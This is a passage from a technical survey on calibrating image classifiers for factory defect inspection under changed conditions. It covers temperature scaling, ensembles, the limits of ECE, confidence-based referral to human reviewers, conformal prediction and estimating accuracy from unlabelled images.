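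They combined these models with calibration methods applied after training. Besides temperature scaling, they tested isotonic regression, which replaces each score with the accuracy measured at similar scores and never maps a higher score to a lower accuracy. Energy-based calibration gives each image its own temperature, calculated from its logits. Density-aware calibration adjusts the temperature according to how far the image's embeddings lie from those of known images.

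Without correction after training, combining label smoothing with entropy regularisation works best. For networks trained from scratch, the combination had the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks, and on Living17 and Entity30 its ECE was half that of ordinary training. Neither method was as reliable alone. With correction after training, however, no loss consistently beat cross-entropy, so a plant that calibrates its model afterwards has little reason to retrain it with a special loss.

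The elaborate corrections were disappointing. Density-aware calibration, which was designed for shifted data, helped substantially on the mammograms but made some results worse on the tissue slides and did little on several other tasks. Adding some unrelated images to the calibration set, a much simpler method, produced the largest improvement.

### Adding unrelated images

The unrelated images were photographs of textures, the same ones for every task, including the X-rays. The researchers labeled each texture with equal probability for every class, such as 50/50 in a two-class task. They then fitted the temperature on the textures and ordinary calibration images together. About one texture for every ten ordinary images worked well for most tasks and methods. Under shift, every method did better with the textures than without them, and the difference was statistically significant. Once all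 the methods used textures, there was no significant difference between them. Plain temperature scaling with textures was at least as good as energy-based calibration, which was designed for shifted images.

The texture images can only have helped the model grade mammograms by changing the temperature, the one number that temperature scaling adjusts. In the earlier example, 1,000 validation images had a logit gap of 3 and the model was right on about 820. Adding 100 textures with the same gap and labels split 50/50 lowers the best-fitting confidence from about 82% to (820 + 50) / 1,100 = 79%, and raises the temperature from about 2.0 to 2.3.

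| | Accuracy | Confidence without textures | Confidence with textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar images | 82% | 82% | 79% |
| Shifted images | 70% | 82% | 79% |

The model's confidence is now lower on all images, so it is less overconfident on shifted images and slightly underconfident on familiar ones. With real textures, the logit gaps vary and the effect can be larger. Roschewitz and colleagues saw this trade-off on five of their eight tasks. Methods that used textures had much lower calibration errors under shift but sometimes substantially higher ones on the original kind of image.

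This is a serious drawback for monitoring, because an inspection line runs under familiar conditions on most days, and on those days the recalibrated model's estimated accuracy would be too low. On the day of the shift, the estimate would still be 79%. A higher temperature limits the damage from overconfidence, but it doesn't help an engineer detect a change. Which images count as unrelated also depends on what the model inspects. Textures, for example, are a poor choice for a model that inspects fabric or brushed metal.

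### Pretrained models and ensembles

Roschewitz and colleagues also fine-tuned several foundation models, which are large networks already trained on huge collections of images. Under shift, these were considerably better calibrated than networks trained from scratch, whichever correction the researchers used. They checked whether the models' larger size explained this and concluded that the pretraining did. Textures still helped, and temperature scaling with textures gave the best average calibration across familiar and shifted data on six of the eight tasks.

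*An Empirical Study Into What Matters for Calibrating Vision-Language Models* (2024) supports the case for pretraining. It compared classifiers trained on a standard photograph collection with models trained on images and text together, and found that temperature scaling calibrated the image-text models well on both familiar and shifted test images.

An ensemble is a group of models whose predictions are averaged. Suppose three models give a part a 95%, 95% and 40% probability of being good. The first two call it good with 95% confidence and the third calls it defective with 60% confidence, so their average confidence is 83%. The ensemble calls the part good with 77% confidence. An ensemble's confidence cannot exceed the average confidence of its members, and it is lower whenever they disagree about the class. Disagreement tends to be more common on unfamiliar images, so an ensemble's confidence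 can fall under shift in a way that a fixed temperature cannot reproduce.

Roschewitz and colleagues found that groups of three models were better calibrated under shift than single models. Applying temperature scaling to each model before averaging worked better on shifted images, while scaling the averaged prediction often worked better on familiar ones. This makes sense because averaging three calibrated models lowers confidence, and a temperature fitted afterwards on familiar images reverses that.

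Textures are better left out for ensembles. Adding them often made calibration worse on shifted images, notably eye scans, mammograms and tissue slides, and did even more harm on familiar images, probably because averaging the models' predictions had already lowered confidence enough. An ensemble of fine-tuned foundation models worked best overall, with an ordinary temperature fitted separately for each model and no textures. An inspection station could use this method if it has time to run three large networks on every part.

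### When calibration survives covariate shift

Covariate shift doesn't always damage calibration. *Expectation Consistency Loss* gives the exact condition under which it does no harm. For each confidence score, the old and new images that receive it must have the same average true probability of each class.

A model that is calibrated on average at validation can lose calibration when the mix of parts changes, if its overconfidence on some parts had offset its underconfidence on others. For example, a model might give every part a confidence of 80% but be right about 90% of shiny parts and 70% of dull ones. If half the parts are shiny, its accuracy is 80%, which matches its confidence. If only a fifth are shiny, accuracy falls to 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 70% = 74%, while confidence stays at 80%. A model that was right about 80% of each kind would stay calibrated under any mix. An engineer can look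 for this problem before the mix changes by checking calibration separately for each product variant, work shift or camera.

The same paper turns the condition into a training method, which retrains the classifier on labelled old images and unlabelled new ones so that, at each confidence level, the two groups have similar estimated class probabilities. In one experiment, the classifier was trained on handwritten digits and tested on house numbers in photographs. With a small network, the ECE was 61.9% without calibration, 61.3% with temperature scaling and 21.5% with the new method. Calibration with labels from the house-number photographs reduced it to 1.0%.

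An average error of 21.5 percentage points is still too large for estimating accuracy. The method also needs the true class probabilities, which it estimates with an additional output layer trained on the old labels. That layer has no better information about a new kind of mark than the original classifier. The gap between 21.5% and 1.0% is a good measure of how much labels help in this case.

Zhang and colleagues' method needs no images from the new conditions. They remove fine detail from some of the training images, much as strong JPEG compression does, so that the network relies more on shape. Removing detail alone makes the network underconfident on ordinary images, so they also adjust each training step to avoid worsening calibration on those images. On the new Office-Home style, ECE fell from 36.5% to 20.4%, or to 13.9% with temperature scaling. On tissue slides from another hospital,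 ECE fell from 12.2% to 2.4%.

The method is risky for inspection, where the fine detail may be the defect. A network that ignores this detail might be well calibrated but miss hairline cracks. Even on the tissue slides, results varied by network. For one type, ECE on the new hospital's slides fell from 16.3% to 10.1%, but accuracy also fell, from 82.4% to 76.0%.

### Prompt-tuned models and new classes

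Some inspection projects now start from a vision-language model such as CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing it with short text descriptions. Prompt tuning adapts such a model by learning a few extra inputs from a small number of labelled images, without changing the model. Sharifdeen, Shamshad and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, used 16 images per class on 11 datasets. Most of the datasets show everyday objects and scenes, but one contains textures and another satellite images.

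Prompt tuning upset calibration in two directions. The models tended to be underconfident about classes included in the tuning and overconfident about new ones. One temperature can't correct both, since it either raises or lowers all the confidence scores. The table gives the average ECE for two ways of tuning:

| | No correction | Temperature scaling | The researchers' method |
|---|---|---|---|
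| CoOp, tuned classes | 6.35% | 2.96% | 2.93% |
| CoOp, new classes | 12.45% | 9.45% | 4.79% |
| MaPLe, tuned classes | 3.19% | 2.89% | 2.78% |
| MaPLe, new classes | 5.76% | 7.28% | 4.23% |

The method changes training to discourage large variations in the gap between the top logits and to keep the text embeddings statistically similar to those of the original CLIP. This clearly helps, but CLIP's average ECE on the new classes was 4.43% before any tuning, so most of the gain restores calibration that tuning had lost. On textures, the dataset most like surface inspection, MaPLe's ECE for new classes was 12.2%. Temperature scaling raised it to 16.5%, while this method lowered it to 7.4%.

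The new classes in these tests are easier for the model than a new defect in a factory, because the model is given their names, and nobody has written a description of a defect that has never occurred. If the model can only choose among "good" and the known defects, it has to mislabel a new one, and any confidence it assigns to that label is too high.

### Labels on which people disagree

All these measurements treat the label as certain, but inspectors can disagree about a faint scratch. If seven out of ten call it a defect, the database will probably record "defective". Fitting a temperature to such records rewards high confidence in "defective", although 70% would better describe the inspectors' opinion.

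Dogah measured the effect on 10,000 small photographs, each labelled by about 51 people on average. Dogah fitted one temperature to single labels and another to the full spread of human answers, then compared them using the Brier score, where lower is better. The score sums the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the targets across classes, then averages these sums over the images. If the model assigns a 90% probability to "defective" and 70% of inspectors call the part defective, the part contributes 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08.

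On the photographs, the single-label temperature worsened scores by 0.002 to 0.003, a real but tiny effect against total scores of around 0.14. On sentence pairs whose meaning people dispute, it worsened them by 0.045 to 0.134. Borderline defects may be more like the sentences, since the photographs show ordinary things such as cats and lorries that people mostly agree on. Dogah tested only fairly small models, and one of the two sets of sentences was so hard that the models did little better than guessing. The experiment also didn't involve a change in the images, but it suggests that a plant whose inspectors often disagree should record several opinions on its calibration images.

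### How ECE can mislead

Most of the results above use the expected calibration error (ECE), which depends on how the engineer groups the predictions, so some apparent successes and failures may come from the measure itself. Suppose a model makes 50 predictions at 82% confidence and gets 46 right, then makes 50 at 88% and gets 39 right. If the engineer puts all 100 in one group, the average confidence and accuracy are both 85%, so the ECE is zero. If the engineer splits them at 85% confidence, each group has a gap of 10 points, so the ECE is 10%. Dogah cites work by Kumar and colleagues (2019) showing that grouping tends to make ECE too low for similar reasons.

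Small samples have the opposite effect. If a perfectly calibrated model makes ten predictions at 80% confidence, it will often get seven or nine right instead of eight. The average gap between confidence and measured accuracy is 9.7 points, all of it due to chance. With 1,000 predictions, it is about one point. ECE adds up the sizes of the gaps regardless of direction, so chance errors in different groups don't cancel. It is therefore hard to compare ECE on a large validation set with ECE on the few dozen labelled parts that a plant might collect after a change.

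ECE's worst weakness for inspection is that a model can have an ECE of zero and still miss every defective part, as in the first section's example. A model can also have a low ECE when its rejections are unreliable. Suppose a model inspects 10,000 parts. It passes 9,900 at 99% confidence, and 9,801 of those passes are correct. It rejects 100 at 95% confidence, and only 45 of those rejections are correct. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 50 points for the rejections, but they are only 1% of the parts, so the ECE is just 0.5%.

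Zhang and colleagues also report class-wise ECE, which measures calibration separately for each class. The usual formula still weights each group by its share of all the images, so in this example the result for the "defective" class would also be 0.5%. An engineer would do better to calculate the gap among rejected parts alone and, if possible, among parts known to be defective.

Roschewitz and colleagues report the Brier score alongside ECE, partly because it doesn't require grouping predictions by confidence. The Brier score also reflects accuracy, so an improvement doesn't necessarily mean better calibration. Its average can hide poor results on rare defects as easily as ECE can.

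Rožanec and colleagues, who studied the printed shaver logos, tried to measure calibration without labels. One of their measures compares the spread of a model's confidence scores with an ideal in which every confidence range contains the same number of predictions. They report that such measures captured information that normally requires labels. But a calibrated model doesn't need an even spread. A model that gives every part a confidence of 99% and is right 99% of the time is perfectly calibrated but would do badly on this measure. The measure also wouldn't change if accuracy fell while the confidence scores stayed the same.

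### Calibration on industrial images

There is little direct evidence from manufacturing. In *Beyond CLIP*, Megahed and Chen (2026) measured calibration on five image sets: metal pan surfaces, 3D-printed plastic, textiles, car assemblies with missing pipe staples, and simulated metal microstructures. They compared CLIP with Jev and Clef-Flash, two recent models that take a question, some possible answers and an image, and assign a probability to each answer. Each question to the two newer models included two example images per class.

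CLIP's raw scores in earlier work on the same images show how far confidence and accuracy can diverge. They clustered near 50% for good and defective parts alike, even on image sets where CLIP classified most parts correctly. Megahed and Chen corrected the scores of all three models with Platt scaling, which is similar to temperature scaling but adds a second number that can shift every score towards one class. For most image sets they fitted it on 25 separate labelled images per class. Accuracy and ECE after the correction were as follows:

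| Images | Number tested | Jev | Clef-Flash | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pans | 78 | 100% / 20.5% | 88.5% / 24.9% | 64.1% / 29.0% |
| 3D printing | 200 | 75.0% / 13.4% | 71.0% / 9.1% | 71.5% / 18.0% |
| Textiles | 200 | 96.5% / 8.0% | 84.0% / 6.4% | 97.5% / 8.0% |
| Pipe staples | 100 | 94.0% / 10.8% | 99.0% / 10.8% | 57.0% / 11.8% |
| Microstructure | 450 | 90.2% / 5.9% | 86.7% / 7.8% | 93.3% / 11.9% |

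The correction improved the Brier score in 13 of the 15 cases, but errors of 6% to 29% remained even without any deliberate shift. Jev classified all 78 pans correctly with an average confidence of only about 80%. Small samples account for some of these errors, since the researchers divided the test images among ten groups. Isotonic regression gave a lower ECE in eight of the ten cases for the two newer models, but in some cases it produced a much higher log loss, which heavily penalises confident mistakes.

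A correction can also make decisions worse, as it did for the pans. CLIP ranked them almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999, and 91.0% of its original decisions were right. After Platt scaling, accuracy fell to 64.1% and CLIP missed 72% of the defective pans. Only ten labelled images per class were available outside the test set, so there was no independent set for fitting the correction. The fitted shift put most defective pans on the wrong side of the 50% threshold. Temperature scaling could not have caused these errors, because it never changes the predicted class.

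Engineers first have to convert an anomaly detector's scores to probabilities. *Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection* (2026) does this with Platt scaling in tests on tabular data, and notes that benchmarks usually report ranking measures, which don't measure whether a probability is reliable. The conversion needs labelled anomalies, which many plants lack.

Megahed and Chen used images taken under fairly stable conditions and left changes in lighting and equipment to future research. A later section describes a filter based on calibrated confidence that failed on two production lines.

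Their test sets also contain equal numbers of good and defective parts, unlike a production line. This difference alone would make the scores miscalibrated on the line. When half of all parts are defective, a calibrated score of 80% means the odds that a part is defective are 4 to 1. If only 1% of parts are defective and each class looks the same as before, the odds fall to 4 × 0.01/0.99, or about 0.04 to 1. The same image still scores 80% but has about a 4% chance of showing a defective part.

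## Rejecting individual predictions: confidence thresholds, novelty scores and prediction sets

In selective prediction, an inspection station passes or rejects the parts it classifies with high confidence and refers the doubtful ones to a person. The method helps only if most of the model's errors are among the doubtful parts. When conditions on the line change, the model can make errors with high confidence, which no reviewer sees, or classify so many parts with low confidence that the reviewers can't keep up.

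### Coverage and the error rate

*RobustDefect-LLM* (2026) gives a typical rule for surface defects. The station refers a part if the classifier's confidence is below 0.90 or if the two most likely classes are less than 0.10 apart. It accepts, reworks or rejects the other parts, depending on how serious that type of defect is. (The second condition is redundant. If the top class has at least 0.90, the next has at most 0.10, so they are at least 0.80 apart.)

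Coverage is the share of parts the model decides itself. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, pair it with the model's accuracy on those parts. Both depend on the threshold. Suppose a model classifies 1,000 validation parts and gets 41 wrong, about the same error rate as in the first section:

| Refer if confidence is below | Parts referred | Coverage | Errors among decided parts | Error rate among decided parts |
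|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 0 | 100% | 41 | 4.1% |
| 0.70 | 30 | 97% | 26 | 2.7% |
| 0.90 | 80 | 92% | 16 | 1.7% |
| 0.99 | 200 | 80% | 4 | 0.5% |

The first 30 referrals remove 15 errors, or one for every two parts reviewed, while the last 120 remove only 12, or one for every ten. With a perfect ranking, 41 referrals would have removed every error.

The overall error rate can hide missed defects. At the first section's error rates, about 40 of the 41 errors are good parts that the model rejects, and only one is a defective part that it passes. If the model passed that part with 99.5% confidence, even the strictest threshold would not catch it. Separate thresholds for passing and rejecting may make sense. This model rejects only about 49 parts in 1,000, so one person could check all of them.

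### Ranking and calibration

To choose which parts to refer, a plant needs a score that ranks them by how likely the model is to be wrong. The score doesn't have to be calibrated. Suppose a model gives three parts confidences of 99%, 95% and 80%, but the true probabilities that it is right are 90%, 75% and 55%. The model is badly overconfident, but the plant would still refer the part most likely to be misclassified first. A model that gives every part 96% and is right 96% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help the plant choose which parts to refer.

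Rabanser and Papernot point out that a correction which preserves the order of the scores also preserves the set of parts decided at any given coverage. Temperature scaling is such a correction when there are two classes. The confidence is then

1 / (1 + exp(−gap / T)),

where the gap is the difference between the two logits. Whatever the temperature T, a larger gap gives a higher confidence, so the order of the parts cannot change.

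With three or more classes, temperature scaling can change which of two images has the higher confidence. In one of their examples, an image with logits of −2, −3 and −3 has a confidence of 57.6%, and another with logits of 0, −0.1 and −3 has 51.2%. At a temperature of 3, the confidences are 41.1% and 42.8%, so the second image ranks higher. Such swaps require finely balanced logits. In tests on small photographs in 100 classes, temperature scaling improved calibration but left the quality of the ranking almost unchanged.

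The numerical threshold still has to change when the temperature does. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 lowers the confidence for a part with a logit gap of 3 from 95% to 82%, so a station that refers everything below 90% would start to refer it.

*Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) also shows that calibration can change without affecting error detection, here in models that label every pixel of an image. For one model, temperature scaling raised the calibration error from 0.035 to 0.043, while the AUROC for finding wrong pixels stayed at 0.722.

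### Alternatives to softmax confidence

The energy score is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits, log Σ exp(z_j), though some papers reverse its sign. Unlike softmax confidence, it depends on the size of the logits as well as the differences between them. Logits of 4 and 1 give a score of 4.05, and logits of 104 and 101 give 104.05, although softmax confidence is 95% in both cases. A foreign image that produces unusually small logits would therefore get a low energy score even if one logit is well above the rest.

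This property is less useful for finding the model's errors. Logits of 4 and 4 give a score of 4.69, while logits of 4 and 1 give 4.05, so energy ranks a part on which the model is split 50/50 above one it classifies with 95% confidence.

Distance scores compare a new image's embedding with those of known images. The simplest uses the distance to the nearest stored embeddings. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far the new embedding is from a class's average embedding, giving more weight to deviations in directions where the known images vary little.

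In an ensemble, disagreement between the models is a further signal. Suppose three models all give one part a 70% probability of being good, but give another part probabilities of 100%, 100% and 10%. The average is 70% for both parts. All three models rate the first part as borderline, whereas their predictions for the second conflict, which may mean that it is unlike anything in their training data.

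Recognising a foreign image is a different task from catching an error on a familiar one. *Courtroom Analogy* (2026) compared five-member ensembles with a single model designed to express uncertainty, using small photographs in ten classes. The ensembles were slightly better at finding misclassified images, scoring 99.3 against 99.2 on a scale up to 100. The single model was better at recognising house numbers as foreign, scoring 91.6 against 84.8.

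*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues more generally that a classifier learns features that separate its known classes, and that these features do not necessarily show whether an image belongs to any of them. The paper also argues that ensembles become worse at recognising out-of-distribution images as they get more in-distribution training data.

### Benchmarks for catching the model's own errors

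Recent benchmarks use photographs of everyday objects. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) compares 20 scores on networks trained on ImageNet, a standard image collection with 1,000 classes. The comparison covers 77 shifted conditions, including noise and blur at several strengths, unusually difficult photographs, and drawings. The table gives each score's average AUROC for three types of network, one per column. AUROC here is the probability that the score rates a random wrong prediction as more doubtful than a random correct one.

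| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| Energy | 0.774 | 0.760 | 0.675 |
| Distance to nearest stored embeddings | 0.494 | 0.525 | 0.684 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.423 | 0.807 | 0.776 |
| CANARY (the researchers' method) | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.841 |

Softmax confidence beat the energy and distance scores on all three networks. On one network, the Mahalanobis distance did worse than chance, so wrongly predicted images tended to be closer to the training data than correctly predicted ones.

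CANARY combines softmax confidence with a measure of how far the image's embedding is from those of correctly classified training images of the predicted class. Before measuring this distance, it removes the main directions in which the embeddings vary, because these mostly separate the classes and softmax confidence already reflects them. The combination was at least as good as softmax confidence alone in 382 of 385 tests across five networks, but the gains were small, less than 0.01 in each column of the table.

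Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, found more room for improvement. They tested CLIP and EVA, another large pretrained model, on mixtures of ordinary and shifted photographs. Their measure averages the error rate over all levels of coverage and adjusts for the model's accuracy, so that zero means perfect ranking and one means ranking no better than chance:

| Score | CLIP | EVA |
|---|---|---|
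| Softmax confidence | 0.387 | 0.264 |
| Energy | 1.15 | 0.573 |
| Distance to nearest stored embeddings | 0.474 | 0.282 |
| Gap between the two largest logits | 0.200 | 0.172 |
| Gap combined with distances to past correct and wrong predictions | 0.163 | 0.166 |

The gap between the top logits did much better than softmax confidence, but with two classes both scores rank parts in the same order, so a classifier that only separates good from defective parts would gain nothing from using the gap. The combined score also needs images that the model is known to have misclassified, which a plant may not have. With only 0.1% of the labelled images, about one per class, the combined score did no better on ordinary photographs than the gap alone.

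Adding a distance measure to softmax confidence can make rejection less reliable. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a network on small photographs in ten classes and tested it on 10,000 unshifted images. The 5,000 predictions with the highest softmax confidence included eight errors. When the ranking also used the distance to the average embedding of the predicted class, the top 5,000 included 34 errors. This was a single training run with a simple type of distance, so it doesn't rule out better combinations.

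Ensembles have performed better. Rabanser and Papernot found that averaging five networks improved the ranking more than the other methods they tried, and *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) found ensembles better than single networks at accuracy, calibration and recognising foreign images. Softmax confidence is a sensible starting point for a classifier, and an ensemble is the most promising upgrade if there is time to run it. However, none of these comparisons used inspection images, where a defect may cover only a few pixels. The poor results for stored embeddings don't apply to anomaly detectors that use them to find defects rather than to predict a classifier's mistakes.

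### Recognising changed conditions from one image

A novelty score may not reliably show when a single image comes from changed conditions. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (Almansour and Tonguz, 2026) tested six novelty scores on aerial images. A classifier's accuracy fell from 98.2% on the original collection to 84.4% on another, but the scores distinguished images in the two collections with an AUROC of only 0.71 to 0.77. A station using a score this weak would either miss many changed images or refer many ordinary ones.

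*From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues, 2026) reports that PatchCore and a similar anomaly detector, though good at finding local defects, were ineffective at recognising changes that affect a whole photograph. This may be an advantage if the change is harmless, since the detector will not reject good parts because of it.

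New kinds of object are also harder to detect once conditions have changed. According to *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026), changes such as different illumination reduce the AUROC of some novelty detectors to about 0.5. In a factory, a dim lamp could similarly make every good part look unfamiliar, so that a part with a new defect would no longer stand out.

### Split conformal prediction

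Conformal prediction gives each part a set of plausible labels and guarantees how often the set contains the correct one. A station can act on sets with one label and refer the rest. The original version retrains the model for every possible label of every new part, as *Reliable uncertainty quantification for 2D/3D anatomical landmark localization using multi-output conformal prediction* (2025) explains. The split version trains it once and sets aside some labelled data for calibration. With two classes and a target of 95%, it works like this:

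1. Set aside 99 labelled parts that played no role in training.
2. Give each of these parts a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to its correct label. A high score means the model did badly.
3. Sort the scores and take the 95th smallest. In general, for n parts and an allowed error rate α, this is number (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Suppose it is 0.70.
4. For a new part, include every label whose score is at most 0.70, which means every label with a probability of at least 30%.

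| Probability of good / defective | Set | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 / 0.02 | Good | Pass |
| 0.60 / 0.40 | Good, defective | Refer |
| 0.10 / 0.90 | Defective | Reject |

In this example the procedure amounts to a confidence threshold of 0.70. If the 95th score had been 0.20, a label would have needed a probability of 0.80, and the part in the second row would have had an empty set. It would make sense to refer that part too.

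The method guarantees that the set contains the correct label with a probability of at least 95%. (Papers on conformal prediction call this probability "coverage", which differs from the share of parts the model decides.) The guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate or miscalibrated, because the argument depends only on the order of the scores. If the 99 calibration parts and one new part are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 parts is equally likely, the new part's score is equally likely to have any rank from first to hundredth. It is therefore among the 95 smallest with a probability of 95%. After a lamp dims, new parts may tend to have higher scores than the calibration parts, and the argument fails.

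### What the guarantee leaves out

The 95% coverage is an average over all parts. A set with both labels always contains the correct one, so the errors are concentrated among the parts that the model classifies without human review. Suppose 200 of 1,000 parts get both labels and the other 800 get one. If 50 sets are wrong, the error rate among those 800 is 6.25%.

The guarantee also does not apply to each class separately. If 1% of parts are defective, the first section's model that calls every part good would exceed the 95% target while missing every defect.

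An engineer can fix this by calibrating each class separately, using only parts of that class. *Uncertainty-aware Feedback Loop Diagnosis* (2026) does this for defects in semiconductor wafers. The system examines an image patch by patch until it reaches a decision. If it hasn't reached one after the last patch, it outputs the classifier's answer anyway. A plant could keep the benefit of the guarantee by referring those wafers instead.

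Separate calibration needs labelled examples of every class. A 95% guarantee for defective parts requires at least 19 of them, and a 99% guarantee requires at least 99. With fewer, the procedure has to include "defective" in every set, so the station can't pass any part without a review. A separate guarantee for each type of defect requires that many examples of each type, so it can't cover a defect that has never occurred.

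The same calculation works for an anomaly detector, using the anomaly scores of good parts. *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) uses conformal prediction to set thresholds for an inspection robot. If a station rejects any part that scores above all of 99 good calibration parts, a new good part exchangeable with them has at most a 1% chance of rejection, averaged over all possible calibration samples. Deng's method in the first section needs 299 parts for a 1% limit because its limit holds with 95% confidence for the threshold actually chosen.

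Gogulapati's test directly bounds the error rate among the images the model decides. For each candidate threshold, it counts the errors among labelled calibration images and calculates an upper limit on the true error rate. With 1,000 calibration images and a 5% target, one threshold let the model decide 84.8% of the test images, of which 2.1% were wrong. With 250 calibration images, the model could decide only 70.8%. Like conformal prediction, the test assumes that new images come from the same source as the calibration images.

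Weighted conformal prediction can handle covariate shift. It weights each calibration part and the new part by the ratio P_new(x) / P_old(x) from the second section, so the engineer needs to know this ratio and the new images must resemble some old ones. Suppose 99 calibration parts each have a weight of 1 and the new part has a weight of 10 because such images used to be rare. The new part then has 10/109, or 9%, of the total weight. This is more than the allowed 5%, so its prediction set must contain both labels and the method refers the part. This is safe, but the method would refer most parts if most images were unfamiliar.

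Adaptive versions adjust the allowed error rate as labels arrive, making the sets larger after an error and slightly smaller after a success. They can keep the long-run error rate near its target even as the data drift, but they need labels for the parts the model decides on its own. If only two-label sets go to a reviewer, every reviewed set contains the correct label, so the method would record only successes and keep making the sets smaller, no matter how many errors the model made on unreviewed parts.

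### Confident errors that nobody reviews

Referral can't correct an error if the score marks the part as safe. Shin and Kim describe a case their own method cannot detect, in which a shifted image looks typical of the wrong class. In a factory, this could happen when a lamp dims and a scratch no longer shows. The part then looks like a good one, so confidence, distance and ensemble disagreement may all fail to flag it.

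Referral can also become less effective when the images shift, which is when the plant most needs it. Rabanser and Papernot added increasingly severe damage to photographs and also tested a model on tissue slides from another hospital. As the shift grew, accuracy at a given coverage fell further below that of a perfect ranking. *TrustLoRA* (2025) also found that covariate shift makes the confidence scores of correct and wrong predictions overlap more. A threshold that leaves 1.7% errors at validation may leave far more after a change, even if the station refers the same number of parts.

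The order of the checks also matters. *Trustworthy Visual Quality Inspection under Data Scarcity in Manufacturing* (Sapoutzoglou, Ribaira and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for inspecting the printing on Philips shavers. An anomaly detector examines each part first and passes it if its score is below the threshold. Only flagged parts reach the classifier, which identifies the type of defect and refers uncertain cases to a person. A defect that the anomaly detector misses therefore passes without any uncertainty check.

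Their classifier's uncertainty is also largely untested. The researchers had 24 real test images, eight for each of three defect types, and left testing the complete system for later. The most accurate version classified 20 of the 24 correctly, with an ECE of 24.5%.

### More referrals than people can review

A change can also push many parts below the threshold at once. Suppose a line makes 1,250 parts an hour and a reviewer can check 720 an hour, at five seconds each. At the 0.90 threshold in the first table, 8% of parts need review, or 100 an hour. If a dimming lamp raises this to 60%, the reviewer receives 750 parts an hour. Even without breaks, the reviewer falls behind by 30 parts every hour.

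The plant could instead refer a fixed share of parts, say the least confident 8%. The reviewer's workload would stay the same, but more errors could go unreviewed. If the model is now wrong about 200 parts in 1,000, reviewing 80 parts leaves at least 120 errors among the other 920, an error rate of at least 13%. With a fixed threshold, engineers would at least see referrals jump and know that something had changed, though not whether the model's decisions had become worse. Limiting the review queue, and raising an alarm or stopping the production line when the queue is full, seems safer than letting the station pass the excess parts automatically.

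Research on referral has often ignored this problem. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) notes that most systems learn their referral rules in advance from past decisions, and that many leave out capacity limits. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), which concerns language models, treats referrals as a queue, so the penalty for another referral depends on the backlog. A backlog also delays labels, because the system receives the correct label only once an expert has reached the case. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) lets human accuracy vary with the work already done and sets a minimum and maximum workload.

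### How well reviewers judge the parts

Reviewers make mistakes too, which limits how many parts are worth referring. The next table takes the thresholds from the first one and adds a reviewer who is wrong about 10% or 20% of referred parts:

| Parts referred | Model's remaining errors | Total errors, reviewer wrong 10% of the time | Total errors, reviewer wrong 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
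| 0 | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| 30 | 26 | 29 | 32 |
| 80 | 16 | 24 | 32 |
| 200 | 4 | 24 | 44 |

Increasing referrals to the better reviewer from 80 parts to 200 does not reduce the number of errors, because the reviewer makes as many errors on the additional 120 parts as the model did. With the other reviewer, referring 200 parts results in more errors than referring none.

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports the most relevant experiment, in which workers at a Siemens electronics factory judged 200 product images each. All of them saw a reference image and a quality score from an AI model. A randomly chosen group also received heatmaps marking where the model located a possible defect.

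| | Share of defects caught | Average accuracy on good and defective products |
|---|---|---|
| Workers with the score only | 82.0% | 88.6% |
| Workers with the score and heatmap | 93.0% | 96.3% |
| AI alone | 92.9% | 95.6% |

Workers who saw only the score did worse than the AI alone. They correctly overruled 86.4% of its wrong predictions, compared with 96.9% for workers who also saw heatmaps. With or without heatmaps, workers took about five seconds per image.

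These figures may be too optimistic for referred parts. The workers judged a general mix of products, while a referral system would mainly send them products that are difficult for the model, some of which will also be hard for people. Heatmaps may not always help people catch the model's errors. In a parallel experiment with chest X-rays, heatmaps improved radiologists' overall accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8%, but radiologists with heatmaps overruled only 50.8% of the AI's wrong predictions, compared with 57.7% for those without.

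## Experiments in estimating accuracy from unlabelled images

A monitor can also use a classifier's outputs on a batch of unlabelled images to estimate how many predictions are wrong. No estimation method is accurate for every shift, as the second section explained, but one might be accurate enough for the shifts that usually occur. Researchers test this by hiding the labels of labelled images, estimating the accuracy and comparing the estimate with the true accuracy. The experiments below used photographs, satellite images, tissue slides, radar signals and tabular data, so their error figures may not apply to a production line.

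### Four estimates for the same images

Suppose a model correctly classifies 93% of 1,000 validation images, with a mean confidence of 96%. On 1,000 unlabelled production images, its mean confidence is 90%.

The simplest estimator, average confidence, takes that 90% as the accuracy. It would be correct if the classifier were calibrated on the new images, but this one was already three points overconfident at validation. Difference of confidences assumes that the overconfidence stays the same:

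estimated accuracy = validation accuracy − (mean confidence at validation − mean confidence now).

Here that gives 93 − (96 − 90) = 87%.

Average thresholded confidence counts images instead of averaging their scores. The engineer finds the threshold that 93% of the validation images score above, matching the classifier's accuracy on those images. The estimated accuracy on new images is the share that score above the same threshold. If 780 of the 1,000 production images do, the estimate is 78%. The 70 validation images below the threshold may include some that the classifier got right, but it then got an equal number above the threshold wrong. The method assumes that these two numbers will also be equal on the new images.

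The fourth method needs a second classifier, trained on the same images from a different random starting point. The estimated accuracy is the share of new images on which the two classifiers agree. If they disagree on 160 of the 1,000, the estimate is 84%.

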